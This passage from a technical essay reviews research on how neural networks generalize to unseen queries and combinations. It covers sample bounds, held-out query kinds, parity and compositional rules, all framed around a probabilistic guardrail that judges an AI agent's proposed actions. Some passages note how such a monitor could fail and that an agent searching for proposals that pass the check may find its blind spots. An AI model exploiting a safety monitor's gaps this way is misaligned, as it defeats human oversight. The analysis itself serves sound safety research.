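So 2.2 million random questions are enough to answer 99.9% of 1.7 × 10^49 questions correctly. The sample is a tiny fraction of the query space, and nothing in the coverage argument alone indicates that this is possible.

The formula assumes correct answers, but a Predictor may be trained on only one noisy outcome per query. A standard bound for that case has ε² in the denominator. By that bound, about 4.4 billion queries would bring the mean squared distance from the posterior below 0.001, a typical error of about 0.03. That is roughly 2,000 times as many queries as with correct answers, but still easily within a run of 10^15.

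The same formula covers the no-free-lunch case, in which H contains every possible assignment of answers to N queries. Then |H| is 2^N and ln|H| is about 0.69N, so with an ε of 0.001 the formula requires about 690 times as many draws as there are queries. People who cite the size of the query space and people who cite the success of learning can therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about how many candidate rules there are.

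A crude approach for a neural network is to count every setting of its weights as a separate rule. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(1.6 × 10^10) settings, so an error rate of one in a thousand requires about 1.1 × 10^13 queries. A run of 10^15 queries would be enough for that, but an error rate of one in a million would require 1.1 × 10^16. These figures are pessimistic because they treat all settings alike, including those that training would never reach.

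The bound also has conditions that a real system may not meet. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the training queries, which is not guaranteed for a guardrail. Training must also find a rule in H that fits the sample. The river example meets this condition by construction, but in the hash example, a suitable rule could exist that no practical training method can find.

### Average error and the worst case

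Even when all the conditions hold, the bound applies only to the average error. With uniform draws, an error rate of one in a thousand on the river allows up to 1.7 × 10^46 wrong answers, and the formula doesn't identify them. To guarantee that every answer is right, ε would have to be smaller than the probability of a single query, so the required sample, unlike the one for average error, would depend on the size of the query space. It would be about 4 × 10^52, which is larger than the query space itself.

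Low average error can, however, guarantee no errors at all when every imperfect candidate rule is wrong often. Imagine 100 switches and a lamp that is on when an odd number of switches in some secret group are on. There are 2^100 possible groups, and any two of them disagree about the lamp in exactly half of all switch settings, so a candidate rule is either perfect or wrong half the time. By the formula with an ε of one half, 167 random examples are enough to identify the group, and so to predict the lamp correctly in all 1.3 × 10^30 settings, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

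Large neural networks do not have this property. A single additional unit can detect one exact combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs and change the output for that combination alone. A network can therefore follow the right rule almost everywhere and depart from it in a few places that a random sample will almost certainly miss. Neither full support nor the sample bound can show whether ordinary training produces such exceptions, or whether they cluster around particular kinds of question, because that depends on how actual networks behave.

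## How networks do on kinds of question left out of training

Researchers have trained networks to predict any subset of variables from any other subset, and have tested some of them on queries left out of training. The networks do well on new query patterns that resemble those in training, but often do much worse on kinds of query that were left out entirely.

### One network for every pattern

An ordinary network has fixed inputs and outputs, so it can answer only one query pattern. In 2019, Belghazi and colleagues introduced the Neural Conditioner, which takes the pattern as part of its input. It receives the values of the evidence, with blanks for everything else, and two *masks*, lists with a one or a zero for each variable. One mask marks the evidence and the other marks the targets. The network also receives random noise and returns one possible set of values for the targets, so repeating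 the query many times with new noise gives an estimate of the probabilities.

Each training step draws a data point and random masks, and the Neural Conditioner fills in the targets. A second network, the discriminator, receives the evidence, the masks, and either the real targets or the generated ones, and learns to distinguish the two. The Neural Conditioner learns to generate targets that the discriminator classifies as real.

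The first test used three variables with a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in three dimensions), because a formula gives every correct answer. The means were 2, 4 and 6, each variance was 1, and the covariance of the first two variables was 0.5. If the second variable is 5, one above its mean, the first has a mean of 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Three variables allow twelve patterns with at least one piece of evidence and at least one target. Across these twelve, the distance between the network's means and variances and the correct ones ranged from 0.05 to 0.17. VAEAC, a conditional autoencoder that other researchers developed at about the same time, requires every variable to be either evidence or a target, so it could handle only six of the patterns. Its errors on those six ranged from 0.35 to 0.73.

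This test shows that one small network can learn twelve conditional distributions at once. Because Belghazi and colleagues trained the network on all twelve, the test doesn't measure how well it handles patterns left out of training.

Their image experiments did leave patterns out. They trained the network on pictures of house numbers and faces, with rectangular masks covering 10% to 50% of the image. They then tested it on generating whole images from no evidence, restoring images with half the pixels missing, and filling holes of new shapes and sizes. The results look plausible, but the evidence consists of sample pictures, and the only scores measure how well the network's internal features help to classify images, which is a different skill. Plausible samples can also come from the wrong distribution. In the garden example, a network that produced rain on half of the wet mornings would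 generate plausible mornings, although the correct figure is 32%.

Belghazi and colleagues say that their method relies on "a smooth landscape of conditionals", meaning roughly that a small change in which variables are visible should change the answer only a little. Learning one conditional distribution reveals all the others if the variables are copies of each other, but nothing about them if the variables are independent. Images are closer to the first case, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. Even so, they found it essential to limit how sharply the network's internal representation could change with its input, which discouraged the network from memorizing the conditionals it trained on.

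Other worlds are less smooth. In one example, a lamp is on when an odd number of switches in a secret group are on, and each switch is independently equally likely to be on or off. If any switch in the group is hidden, the probability that the lamp is on is exactly one half, regardless of the visible switches. A network trained only on queries that hide at least one of the group's switches would therefore learn to answer 0.5. That training would not teach it to answer differently when every switch is visible and the correct answer is 0 or 1.

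### Building the algorithm into the network

A network may need fewer examples if its design already reflects how evidence spreads from one variable to another. In *Learning undirected models via query training*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and George (2019) based such a network on *belief propagation*, an algorithm that works on a graph of linked variables. Each variable repeatedly sends its neighbours a message about how probable its values are, based on the messages it has received. The link strengths stay the same for every query, and only the evidence changes. The researchers turned ten rounds of messages into ten layers of a neural network, all with the same weights, and trained those weights on random queries in which each variable was equally likely to be evidence or a target.

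Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues give a two-step argument for expecting good answers to unseen queries. First, belief propagation with a single set of link strengths already handles arbitrary queries fairly well, so a good set of weights should exist. Second, the amount of training needed to find it should depend on the number of weights and not on the number of possible queries, much like the sample bound for the river. They acknowledge that the second step is a hope, since nothing guarantees that training will find these weights.

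Researchers tested a network trained by query training on nine datasets, using new data and queries that training had almost certainly never included. The score is the average number of bits of surprise per target variable, so lower is better, and answering 0.5 to every query would score 1. The rival methods learned a model of the data and then ran a general inference algorithm on it. On a census dataset, the network scored 0.167 and the best rival scored 0.215. Query training did best on eight of the nine datasets and came a close second or third on the ninth, which contained DNA sequences.

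The later version of the paper includes a harder test. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues trained a network for 50 passes over 1,572 small images of a face, each with 560 pixels. Even with a new mask every time an image was shown, training covered at most 78,600 of the 4 × 10^168 possible masks. They then tested the network on filling in 5 × 5-pixel patches given the rest of the image. The training masks typically hid about 280 pixels, give or take a few dozen, so training would almost never have included a mask that hid only 25.

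The network scored 1.493 on the patches (lower is better). The best rival scored 1.525, and a model that ignored the evidence scored 1.889. So at least some of what the network learned carried over to a kind of query it was not trained on. The paper gives no score for a network trained on patches, so the mismatch's effect on the score is unknown. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as queries move further from those in training, and they warn of "query overfitting" when the training and test queries have different distributions.

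Another drawback of their method is that it learns a worse model of the data than the one standard methods aim for, hence the paper's subtitle, *Learning a Worse Model to Infer Better Marginals*. Belief propagation makes errors, and training chooses weights that offset these errors on the training queries. The researchers say that running a sophisticated sampling algorithm on the resulting model would probably give catastrophic results. The weights suit one algorithm and one range of queries, so they don't provide a sound model to fall back on for queries outside that range.

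### New patterns and new kinds of query

A *kind of query* is a rule for choosing which pixels to hide, such as "hide a random half of the pixels" or "hide a square in the middle". There are about 3 × 10^234 ways to hide exactly half the pixels of a 784-pixel image, so when a network is trained on random halves, practically every random half it is tested on is new. The test patterns still come from the same distribution as the training patterns, so the average error on a few thousand fresh ones is a good estimate of the average error on all 3 × 10^234. That estimate does not apply to hiding a square in the middle, because random halves never look like that.

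The 2019 paper on query training explains how a network can fail on a new kind of query even with ample data. An older training method, *pseudo-likelihood*, always predicts one variable from all the others. Suppose the data come from two thermometers on the same wall and a nearby pond that sometimes freezes. The second thermometer predicts the first almost perfectly, so training does little to teach the network what ice implies about the temperature. If the second thermometer breaks, the network has to rely on the pond and will do badly, even though the data contained everything it needed, because no training query required it to use the pond. Hiding several variables at once during training fixes this, because the second thermometer is then sometimes hidden along with the first.

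Drawing masks at random may seem to treat all kinds of query equally, but it strongly favours some of them. With 100 variables and an even chance that each non-target variable is evidence, nearly every query has between 30 and 70 pieces of evidence. The probability of exactly three is

C(99, 3) / 2^99 ≈ 2.5 × 10^−25

A run of 10^15 queries drawn uniformly would almost certainly never include one with exactly three pieces of evidence, even though every query has a nonzero chance of being drawn. Short queries like these are the most practical kind, the sort a doctor might ask, and the run could easily cover them if it drew them directly. A simple remedy is to draw the number of pieces of evidence first, uniformly from 0 to 99, and then choose which variables to reveal. One query in 100 then has exactly three pieces.

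### Leaving out one kind at a time

*Adversarially-learned Inference via an Ensemble of Discrete Undirected Graphical Models* (Jeewajee and Kaelbling, 2020) tests this distinction directly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels. It defines four kinds of query. The first hides a random half of the pixels, the second hides a 7 × 7 square in the centre, and the third hides one quadrant. The fourth gives each pixel a 50% chance of switching to a randomly chosen value, then hides a random half of the pixels.

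Jeewajee and Kaelbling trained one VAEAC on all four kinds of query. They also trained versions on only three kinds and tested each on the kind left out. The table gives the percentage of hidden pixels each model guessed correctly. The last column is for their own model, which they trained without queries.

| Kind of query | VAEAC, trained on all four | VAEAC, trained without this kind | Model trained without queries |
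|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 94.2 | 85.5 | 94.5 |
| Centre square | 72.4 | 61.2 | 72.3 |
| Corrupted | 79.8 | 65.1 | 79.2 |
| Quadrant | 87.9 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| Mean | 83.6 | 73.3 | 83.4 |

VAEAC got 94.2% of the pixels right on random halves, although almost none of the test patterns had appeared in training. The centre square is a single pattern, but leaving it out of training lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. So the number of patterns missing from training is a poor guide to the loss in accuracy.

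The largest drop, on corrupted images, is also the hardest to interpret, because corruption changes pixel values as well as which pixels are visible. A network trained without corrupted images has not learned that visible pixels can be wrong, so part of the drop comes from bad evidence rather than a new pattern of visible pixels.

The model in the last column is trained only to produce realistic images. One network generates many sets of link strengths for a graph of pixels, and a discriminator compares the resulting images with real ones. To answer a query, the model draws several sets of link strengths, runs belief propagation with each, and combines the answers. It almost matched the VAEAC trained on all four kinds of query. The same comparison on three other image datasets gave similar results. VAEAC did between 6.7 and 11.7 points worse on average when a kind of query was left out of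 its training, while the model trained without queries was within 0.6 points of the fully trained VAEAC or better.

This is good evidence that the drop comes from the way VAEAC learned, since another model could answer the same queries from the same images. However, training without queries does not guarantee success. GibbsNet, an earlier network that also learns without them, averaged 78.6% on MNIST. The better model also needs more computation for each answer, because it runs belief propagation several times. Jeewajee and Kaelbling suggest that VAEAC may be the best choice for people who are sure that no unseen kind of query will arise.

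Their score has two weaknesses. Most of an MNIST image is background, so a model that always guessed "background" would get most random pixels right, and a drop of ten points is more serious than it sounds. The score also counts only whether the value the model rated more probable was correct. If the posterior for a pixel is 0.32, answers of 0.32 and 0.02 both count as a guess of "no". A guardrail that blocked actions with more than a 5% probability of harm would block an action at 0.32 and allow it at 0.02, but this test could not detect the error.

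### Where a network spends its capacity

A network may also be much less accurate on some kinds of query than on others even if training includes them all. Suppose that a network is too small to tell two queries apart and has to give both the same answer, q. The posterior is 0.1 for the first query and 0.7 for the second, and the first makes up 90% of their combined training weight. The average squared error is

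0.9 × (q − 0.1)² + 0.1 × (q − 0.7)²

This is smallest when q is 0.16. The answer is then off by 0.06 on the common query and by 0.54 on the rare one, so the query with one ninth of the weight has nine times the error. With equal weights, q would be 0.4 and both errors would be 0.3.

The minimum weight that Bengio and colleagues require for safety-related queries should help in a similar way. But in a network of fixed size, improving accuracy on those queries may reduce accuracy on others.

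This trade-off helps explain why the networks of Shih and his co-authors improved when trained on fewer conditionals. The dropped conditionals were redundant, so the networks could still answer every kind of question. But when the centre square was left out of VAEAC's training, the network had no procedure for working out the missing answers from others.

The Sudoku experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that including a pattern in training is not always enough for a network to do well on it. Accuracy differed greatly between two orders of filling the cells. This gap comes from how hard the questions are, not from patterns that training could never produce, since random hiding during training can produce the patterns that arise in either order.

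People may divide their effort in a similar way. Dasgupta and colleagues argue in *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020) that the brain has limited resources for learning to answer queries, so it becomes more accurate on those it encounters often. In their experiment, the queries people saw affected whether they gave too little weight to the prior or to the data.

### Making the model part of the query

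The networks described so far each learn about one fixed distribution, such as images of digits. Since 2024, researchers have built networks that can also take information about the distribution as input. This lets one network answer many more kinds of query and gives researchers more ways to leave a kind out of training.

*Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) describes the Amortized Conditioning Engine, which trains on simulations. For an epidemic, a program might draw an infection rate, simulate case numbers, and then randomly split the rate and the case numbers into evidence and targets. The user can also supply a prior for an unknown quantity with the query, so changing the prior does not require retraining.

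In one test, the network had to infer four unknown settings of a radio simulator from a signal of 101 measurements. The score was the logarithm of the probability density each method gave to the true settings, so higher is better. The network scored 3.14, close to the 3.16 of Simformer, another network that allows arbitrary conditioning. Two more specialized methods scored 1.99 and 2.33. With a narrow prior centred near the true values, the network's score rose to 4.87. For a simpler simulator, it drew 1,000 posterior samples for each of 100 datasets in 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 130 minutes for Simformer.

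These comparisons show that flexibility need not reduce accuracy much, but none of them tests a network on a kind of query left out of its training. Chang and colleagues warn that predictions become unreliable when real data differ from the simulations. They add that large numbers of data points and unknown quantities remain difficult, and that supplying a prior works only for a few quantities, each of which must have its own smooth prior.

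*One Operator for Many Densities* (Tsimpos, Calvello and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for suitable families of joint distributions, one network can in principle take in any member of the family and return its conditional distributions to any desired accuracy. The first theorems require the probability density of the evidence to stay above some fixed positive number, because conditioning means dividing by the probability of the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of 0.5 and the joint probability is 0.25, an error of 0.0001 in the joint probability changes the answer from 0.5 to 0.5002. If the two probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001, the same error changes the answer from 0.5 to 1.

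A guardrail has to judge unusual proposals, so it will often face evidence of the second sort. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The first step of the argument for query training has the same limitation.

Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained a network with some kinds of query left out. The network takes as input a list containing a prior for the unknown quantities and likelihoods, which specify how probable each observation is given those quantities. It returns an approximate posterior in a single pass.

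One study combined four priors with four types of likelihood to make 16 pairs, then trained one set of networks on all 16 and another on only 12. The 12 pairs still included every prior and every likelihood. The researchers measured errors by comparing the networks' answers with those of long, slow sampling runs. On tasks with the four missing pairs, the error in the posterior mean was 0.052 for the networks trained on all 16 pairs and 0.072 for those trained on 12, an increase of 37%. The error in the covariances rose by 20%. On the other tasks, the two sets did about equally well.

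The networks had therefore learned something general about combining a prior with a likelihood, but not well enough to replace training on each pair. Only a quarter of the pairs were left out of training, so this was a mild test compared with a query space where nearly all combinations are missing. The networks were also small (the main version has 4.55 million weights and trained for less than a day on one graphics processor), so a much larger one might do better.

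A new type of likelihood is a harder case, since the network has no way to take it as input. Ko and Domke added one for counts, such as the number of calls a switchboard receives in an hour. They trained a small adapter with 6,224 weights to translate the new likelihood into the network's internal format, and left the other weights unchanged. After about five hours of training, the 90% intervals contained the true value almost exactly 90% of the time. Most of what the network had learned was reusable, but it still needed training on the new type.

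The network accepts problems larger than those in training, but it can fail on them. Training covered up to 16 unknown quantities and 256 observations, and within those limits the network's 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time. That figure was 91% with 320 to 400 observations, but it fell to 57% with 384 to 1,024 observations and to 74% with 24 to 64 unknown quantities. Importance sampling, an extra computation at query time, often makes answers to these larger problems more accurate, but it does not always help when the number of unknown quantities grows. Without a check of this sort, a user cannot tell from a 90% interval whether such intervals contain the true value 91% or 57% of the time.

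## When learning the parts is enough to answer the combinations

Ko and Domke trained their networks on every prior and every likelihood but not on every pair, and the errors were larger on the missing pairs. Missing combinations need not cause larger errors if a fixed rule combines the parts of a question, because anyone who knows the parts and the rule can work out the answer to every combination.

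Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a house will flood this winter, given three yes-or-no facts: whether it stands near a river, whether it has a blocked drain, and whether forecasters expect heavy rain. The *odds* of a flood are the probability of a flood divided by the probability of no flood. If none of these facts holds, the odds are 1 to 64. A nearby river multiplies the odds by 8, a blocked drain by 4, and a forecast of heavy rain by 8, whatever the other facts are (the numbers are invented). If all three hold, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

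Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. In base 2, with each fact counting as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not,

log-odds = −6 + 3 × river + 2 × drain + 3 × rain

Four numbers determine all eight answers. The insurer can find them from houses with at most one of the facts, and then calculate the answers for houses with two or three. Each new fact doubles the number of combinations but adds only one number to find, so with n facts, n + 1 numbers determine all 2^n answers. For 100 facts, 101 numbers are enough for 1.3 × 10^30 combinations.

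Compositional generalization works best when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the answer is known, because the additive rule is then exact. For example, if several laboratories test the same blood sample and make their mistakes independently, each result multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed factor, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

### One interaction

Now suppose a blocked drain is much worse in heavy rain, so the two together multiply the odds by a further 16. The log-odds gain a new term, 4 × drain × rain. If no house in the training data had both a blocked drain and heavy rain, the old rule still fits those data perfectly. For a house far from the river with both, the old rule gives log-odds of −1, a probability of 0.33, but the correct log-odds are 3, a probability of 0.89.

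The old rule is wrong exactly when both facts hold, which is a quarter of all combinations. With 100 facts, one missing number therefore produces about 3.2 × 10^29 wrong answers. Adding that number corrects them all, and the insurer can estimate it from any reasonable sample of houses with both facts.

The garden example has an interaction of this sort. Knowing only that the grass is wet multiplies the odds of rain by about 1.9, and knowing only that the sprinkler is off multiplies them by 1.8. If the odds given both facts were found by multiplying by both factors, the probability of rain would be 0.46. The correct probability is 0.89, because when the sprinkler is off, hardly anything except rain can explain the wet grass.

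With 100 facts there are 4,950 pairs. If only pairs interact, 5,051 numbers determine every answer, counting one for each pair, one for each fact and one constant. If triples interact as well, the total rises to 166,751. Both totals are tiny by the standards of modern training. The total becomes unmanageable only when large groups of facts interact, and it reaches 2^100 if every group can have its own term.

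### Conditions for recombining parts

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, give a general version of the insurer's argument. They consider a function that processes each part separately and then combines the results:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

In the flood example, each φ is the contribution of one fact, and C adds them up. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a model that matches f on the training distribution also matches it on new combinations, under some technical assumptions and three main conditions. The model must use the right combining rule C. Every value of every part must appear somewhere in training, a condition they call *compositional support*. The training combinations must also vary enough to reveal each part completely. If one shape always covers the corner of another in the training pictures, for example,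 the model can't learn what that corner looks like, however many pictures it sees.

The experiments used pictures of two simple shapes that varied in position, size, form and colour. In training, one shape stayed almost fixed while the other varied. The score is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A network that drew the shapes separately and then overlaid them scored 0.951 across all combinations. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on combinations like those in training but −0.500 across all of them. It scored 0.931 across all of them when training sampled from the full range, so it had the capacity to do better.

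Even the network with the right rule scored lower when the conditions didn't hold. Its score fell to 0.895 when some positions never appeared in training, and the errors were concentrated at those positions. It fell to 0.589 when the two shapes always had similar positions, so that one hid part of the other.

The designers know the combining rule for pictures, but Wiedemer and colleagues point out that nobody knows it in advance for language, so a model has to learn it. Their theorem also assumes a perfect match on the training distribution and gives no bound on the error when the match is only close. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, argues that any proof of this kind needs something similar. Li's necessary and sufficient condition is that the steps of the model's computation match the way the task actually breaks down, and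 that the representation of each part carries the information it needs without redundancy. An ordinary network may still generalize when nobody can verify that it meets such a condition, but then only experiments can show that it generalizes.

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied what a network does if nobody builds in the rule. They used *kernel models*, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. Very wide neural networks can behave almost like kernel models. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that when similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, a kernel model can only add up values for the individual parts and for groups of parts that appeared together in training. So such a model can have a value for "blocked drain and heavy rain" only if it trained on a house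 with both.

A model that can score an unseen pair only by adding a value for each item cannot learn some simple rules. Suppose that it is trained on which pairs of email addresses belong to the same person. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But if the model has never seen A and C together, it has only their separate values to add, and no choice of values gives the right answer for every such pair.

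A model can fail on new combinations even when the task is purely additive. In one example, a model learns to add two whole numbers between −4 and 4 by training only on the 17 pairs that contain a zero. It gets all 17 right, but on the other 64 pairs it returns two thirds of the correct sum, so for 3 + 4 it gives about 4.7. During training, the model learned part of each sum as specific to that pair, and this part is missing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep networks that learned to add values attached to pictures.

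Another task had a context cue that determined which of two features mattered. When training left out enough combinations, the cue alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the deep networks relied on it. They did worse than chance on the missing combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld's results show that a network can be trained on every part, fit all its training data and still recombine the parts badly. They do not claim that every network must fail in these ways, and they did not test large language models.

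### Rules that involve few variables at a time

The flood example allowed interactions between pairs. To make this precise for any number of variables, write each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1. Every function of n such variables is a sum of products of the variables, each with its own coefficient. The *degree* is the size of the largest group of variables that has a nonzero coefficient. A majority vote among three people, for example, has degree 3:

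majority = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

Multiplying each answer by a group's variables and averaging the results over random examples gives an estimate of that group's coefficient. The contributions of all the other groups cancel out, apart from noise. The same examples work for every group. By a standard bound, about 530,000 random queries are enough to estimate all 166,751 coefficients of a degree-3 function of 100 variables to within 0.01, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure. This holds even if each query gives only one noisy yes or no.

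However, 166,751 errors of up to 0.01 can add up to a useless answer. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) solves this by setting the small estimates to zero. An inequality from the 1930s implies that a bounded function of low degree has few large coefficients, and that the small ones matter little in total. For a fixed degree and accuracy, the number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. At a one-in-a-million chance of failure, going from 100 variables to 10,000 raises the paper's bound on the number of queries by 25%. At degree 3, the same increase in variables multiplies the number of queries the earlier standard method needs by more than a million. *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023) extends the newer approach to variables with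 more than two values.

So for rules of low degree, the size of the query space hardly matters. But the bound rises steeply with the degree and with the accuracy required. At degree 3, reducing the permitted squared error tenfold multiplies the bound by 10,000. The guarantee covers only the average error when all combinations of values are equally likely, and it applies to rules whose probabilities have low degree. The insurer's rule has low degree in its log-odds, so its probabilities have low degree only approximately.

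### When a whole region is missing

Random sampling leaves scattered gaps, but real training data may lack an entire region. For example, it may include no house with both a blocked drain and heavy rain. Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2023) study what networks do in that case in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They assume the network fits the rest of the data perfectly, so the only question is which of the many rules that fit the data it has learned.

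In their example, a network learns the majority vote of three people, but in training the first two never both vote no. The majority rule fits the six remaining combinations of votes, and so does

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

This rule has degree 2 instead of 3. If the first two people vote no and the third votes yes, the rule gives +1, a clear yes, although the majority voted no. Abbe and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, three simple types of network learn the fit with the least weight on high-degree terms. In their experiments, Transformers (the design behind most language models) tended to do the same. Other designs and very high learning rates weakened the effect.

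A preference for low degree usually helps, because it lets a network learn from a small sample. But in a region that training missed, it makes the network leave out any interaction that only examples from that region would reveal. A guardrail could therefore fail to recognize that two individually harmless steps are harmful together.

It seems that designers can predict these errors only in special cases. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, look at variables with more than two values. Suppose a network learns to multiply two numbers from examples in which at least one of them is always 1. The rule x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the training examples perfectly and has lower degree than multiplication, but it gives 6 instead of 12 for 3 × 4. Pushkin and colleagues found that Transformers given ordinary whole numbers as inputs sometimes learned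 the lowest-degree fit and sometimes a more complicated one.

### When every variable matters

The worst case for learning from parts is *parity*, the rule that the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are on. If all 100 switches count, the only nonzero coefficient is the one for the group of all 100. The coefficients for single switches, pairs and triples are all zero, so estimating them doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on.

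The obstacle is the lack of partial progress, because a rule that leaves out one relevant switch is right only half the time. For a learner who already knows that the rule is a parity, 167 examples are enough. If a relevant switch never moved during training, the lowest-degree fit ignores it and gives the wrong answer for every setting in which that switch has moved.

Other knowledge about the rule can make the problem easy. Abbe and colleagues note that parity treats all variables alike. A model that favours such rules needs to learn only how the lamp depends on the number of switches that are on, which leaves 101 cases instead of 1.3 × 10^30. Whether a question breaks into simple parts therefore depends on which parts the learner uses.

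Full parity over many facts is probably rare outside codes and checksums, but language has small versions of it. Each denial in a chain such as "she denied that he had refused to withdraw the objection" reverses the claim, so a reader who overlooks one gets the opposite meaning.

### Covering every small combination

Software testers have long faced a similar problem. A program with 100 on-off settings has 1.3 × 10^30 configurations, far too many to test, so testers often use a *covering array*, a list of tests that together include every combination of values for each group of, say, three settings.

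Such a list can be surprisingly short. There are 161,700 ways to choose three of the 100 settings, and each triple has eight possible on-off combinations, so the list has to include 1,293,600 combinations. A random test includes any particular one with a probability of 1/8. The chance that m random tests all miss it is (7/8)^m, so the average number of missing combinations is

1,293,600 × (7/8)^m

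A random list of 106 tests misses about 0.92 three-way combinations on average. Since each list misses a whole number of combinations, an average below one means that some lists miss none. A tester can draw random lists of 106 tests until one is complete, or draw a single list of 209, which has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing any combination. The list can be this short because each test includes 161,700 three-way combinations.

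Covering small combinations is useful because software faults tend to involve few settings. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined failure reports for several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. One or two factors triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six. By the same calculation as before, about 1,600 tests are enough to cover every combination of six settings out of 100.

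The evidence from software faults may not show that a modest number of well-chosen queries can expose nearly every interaction when the answers are probabilities. The NIST figures describe known faults, and a fault that needs ten factors is less likely to have been noticed. A crash is also obvious the first time it happens, whereas a single yes-or-no answer gives little information about a probability. That is why the bound for estimating the coefficients was 530,000 queries rather than 106.

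Queries are also much shorter than software configurations. A query that mentions ten statements from a list of 100,000 contains only 120 triples. A training run would need at least 1.1 × 10^13 queries to show every triple in all eight combinations of true and false, which is feasible. It would need at least 3.2 × 10^17 to do the same for groups of four, more than the 10^15 in the training run considered earlier. Most of those groups contain unrelated statements, but the designers could skip them only if they knew which ones they were.

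The evidence raises the most serious doubt about whether learning the parts is enough, because one more fact can reverse a conclusion and another can reverse it again. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a folder, which looks risky. Deleting it looks safe if the folder is a duplicate, risky again if somebody wiped the original last night, and safe after all if somebody restored the original this morning. The last fact matters only in combination with the earlier ones, so a network that had learned how every pair of these facts affects the risk could still get the answer wrong.

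Most everyday questions probably depend on a few facts at a time, but an agent searching for proposals that pass the check may find the exceptions.

An answer can depend jointly on many facts even when the mechanism behind them is simple. In the river example, each day's level depends directly only on the previous day's level, so a reading from ten days ago affects today's estimate only if all nine readings in between are missing. Its effect therefore depends on nine other features of the query. This is an argument for learning the mechanism, which relates only two variables at a time, and computing the answers from it.

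### Experiments on new combinations

Neural networks did poorly on early language tests. In SCAN, from 2018, they translated commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks whose training data included "jump" only by itself mostly failed on "jump twice". In CFQ, from 2019, they translated questions that combined familiar parts in new ways into database queries. Wiedemer and colleagues cited both in 2023 as evidence that machine learning models still largely failed to exploit the compositional nature of their data.

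For a while, making models larger did not seem to solve the problem either. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues on translating sentences into formal structures. After further training on the task, larger models performed about the same as smaller ones or worse. When models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

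*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) gives the best evidence that learning the parts can be enough. Each task combines a few modules from a larger set, for example three out of 16. Each module is a table of weights, and a weighted sum of the chosen tables defines a small network that turns an input into an output. An ordinary network is trained to produce the same output as the small network, given the input and a description of the modules. The researchers held some of the tasks out of training (up to 99.9% in the largest task families) and measured how well the ordinary network did on them.

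A large enough network trained on enough tasks did very well on new ones. For tasks combining three of 16 modules, the R² was 1.00 when the description listed the modules plainly or in simple sentences, and at least 0.95 when it scrambled them or gave only examples of the task. The number of training tasks needed for good results grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also generalized better, even though they had more capacity to memorize.

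Redhardt and colleagues prove that an ordinary network can approximate any task in the family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, while memorizing every task takes exponentially many. They suggest that networks tend to learn the simpler solution, but leave open whether training is guaranteed to find it.

As in the theorem about pictures, results depended on what training included. A module that never appeared in training could not be learned. Results also dropped noticeably when some modules appeared rarely, but not when a few were unusually common.

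The modules must also not fall into separate groups that never mix in training. For example, training queries might combine chemical facts with each other and shipping facts with each other, but never a chemical fact with a shipping fact. Redhardt and colleagues prove that in their setting, different rules can then give the same answers on all the training queries but different answers on the mixtures, so no learner can tell which rule is right. Novel dangers may well involve such mixtures. However, the designers of a query-answering network choose its training queries, so they can mix subjects deliberately, while people who train on existing text have less control.

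Variety also mattered more than volume in other recent experiments. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of image data separately from the number of combinations it covered. Training on more combinations improved performance on new ones, but more data alone did not. Two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

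*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect in a robot that learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robot always trained on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not trained on. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it succeeded on 29% of them, although it did as well on its training commands as it had with the larger vocabulary. It also had fewer training commands with the smaller vocabulary (16 instead of 60), so the experiment doesn't show whether vocabulary size or the number of training commands made the difference.

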